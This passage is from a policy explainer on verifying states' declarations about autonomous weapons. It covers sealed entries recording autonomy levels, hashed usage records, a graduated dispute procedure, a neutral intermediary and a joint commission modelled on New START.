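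The neighbour would have to assume that any gun might fire without approval, which could frighten it into raising its own alert. But relying on an out-of-date entry would be more dangerous, because the neighbour might send a patrol close to State A's guns in the belief that an officer would have to approve each target. State A also has an interest in preventing that, unless it wants a war. A state planning a surprise attack would send nothing, so the neighbour should never treat the absence of this message as a sign of safety.

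State A could also record the highest autonomy level its war orders allow in a sealed entry, and open the entry only after a crisis or a border incident. Its neighbours could then compare the orders with the usage records, though too late to help them during the crisis.

### Who settles a dispute

A state should be able to correct an honest mistake without penalty if it reports the error before anyone else finds it. When a neighbour does find a problem, Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become gradually more severe, beginning with a request for clarification and ending with partial penalties. For State A, these could be:

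1. The neighbour asks a question, and State A answers within 48 hours, as the Vienna Document requires for unusual military activity.
2. State A opens the sealed entry for the post in question.
3. It hands over the usage records of the incident for comparison with the stored hashes.
4. It accepts a visit to the post at short notice.
5. If the neighbour is still not satisfied, it withholds some of its own entries until State A cooperates.

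A neutral organisation could hold the hashes and confirm whether a record is genuine, without having to interpret the record. Altmann proposes a trusted intermediary of this kind for states that want to exchange sealed records before they have a treaty.

A joint commission of officers and engineers from both sides would settle questions of meaning. It might have to decide whether "acts after approval" covers a case where an officer approves 40 targets with one click. It could then write its answer into the definitions so that the two sides didn't have the same argument every year. The commission would also deal with systems that don't fit the form. New START's notification rules, which the U.S. Government publishes, allowed either side to send a message for which no format existed or to raise the matter in the treaty's commission. States exchanging declarations about AI would probably need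 that provision much more often.

Neither body could force State A to cooperate, just as New START's commission could not make Russia attend its meetings. But State A would find it harder to pass off a refusal as ordinary secrecy, because it would have agreed to the procedure in advance and because opening one sealed entry would reveal only one post.
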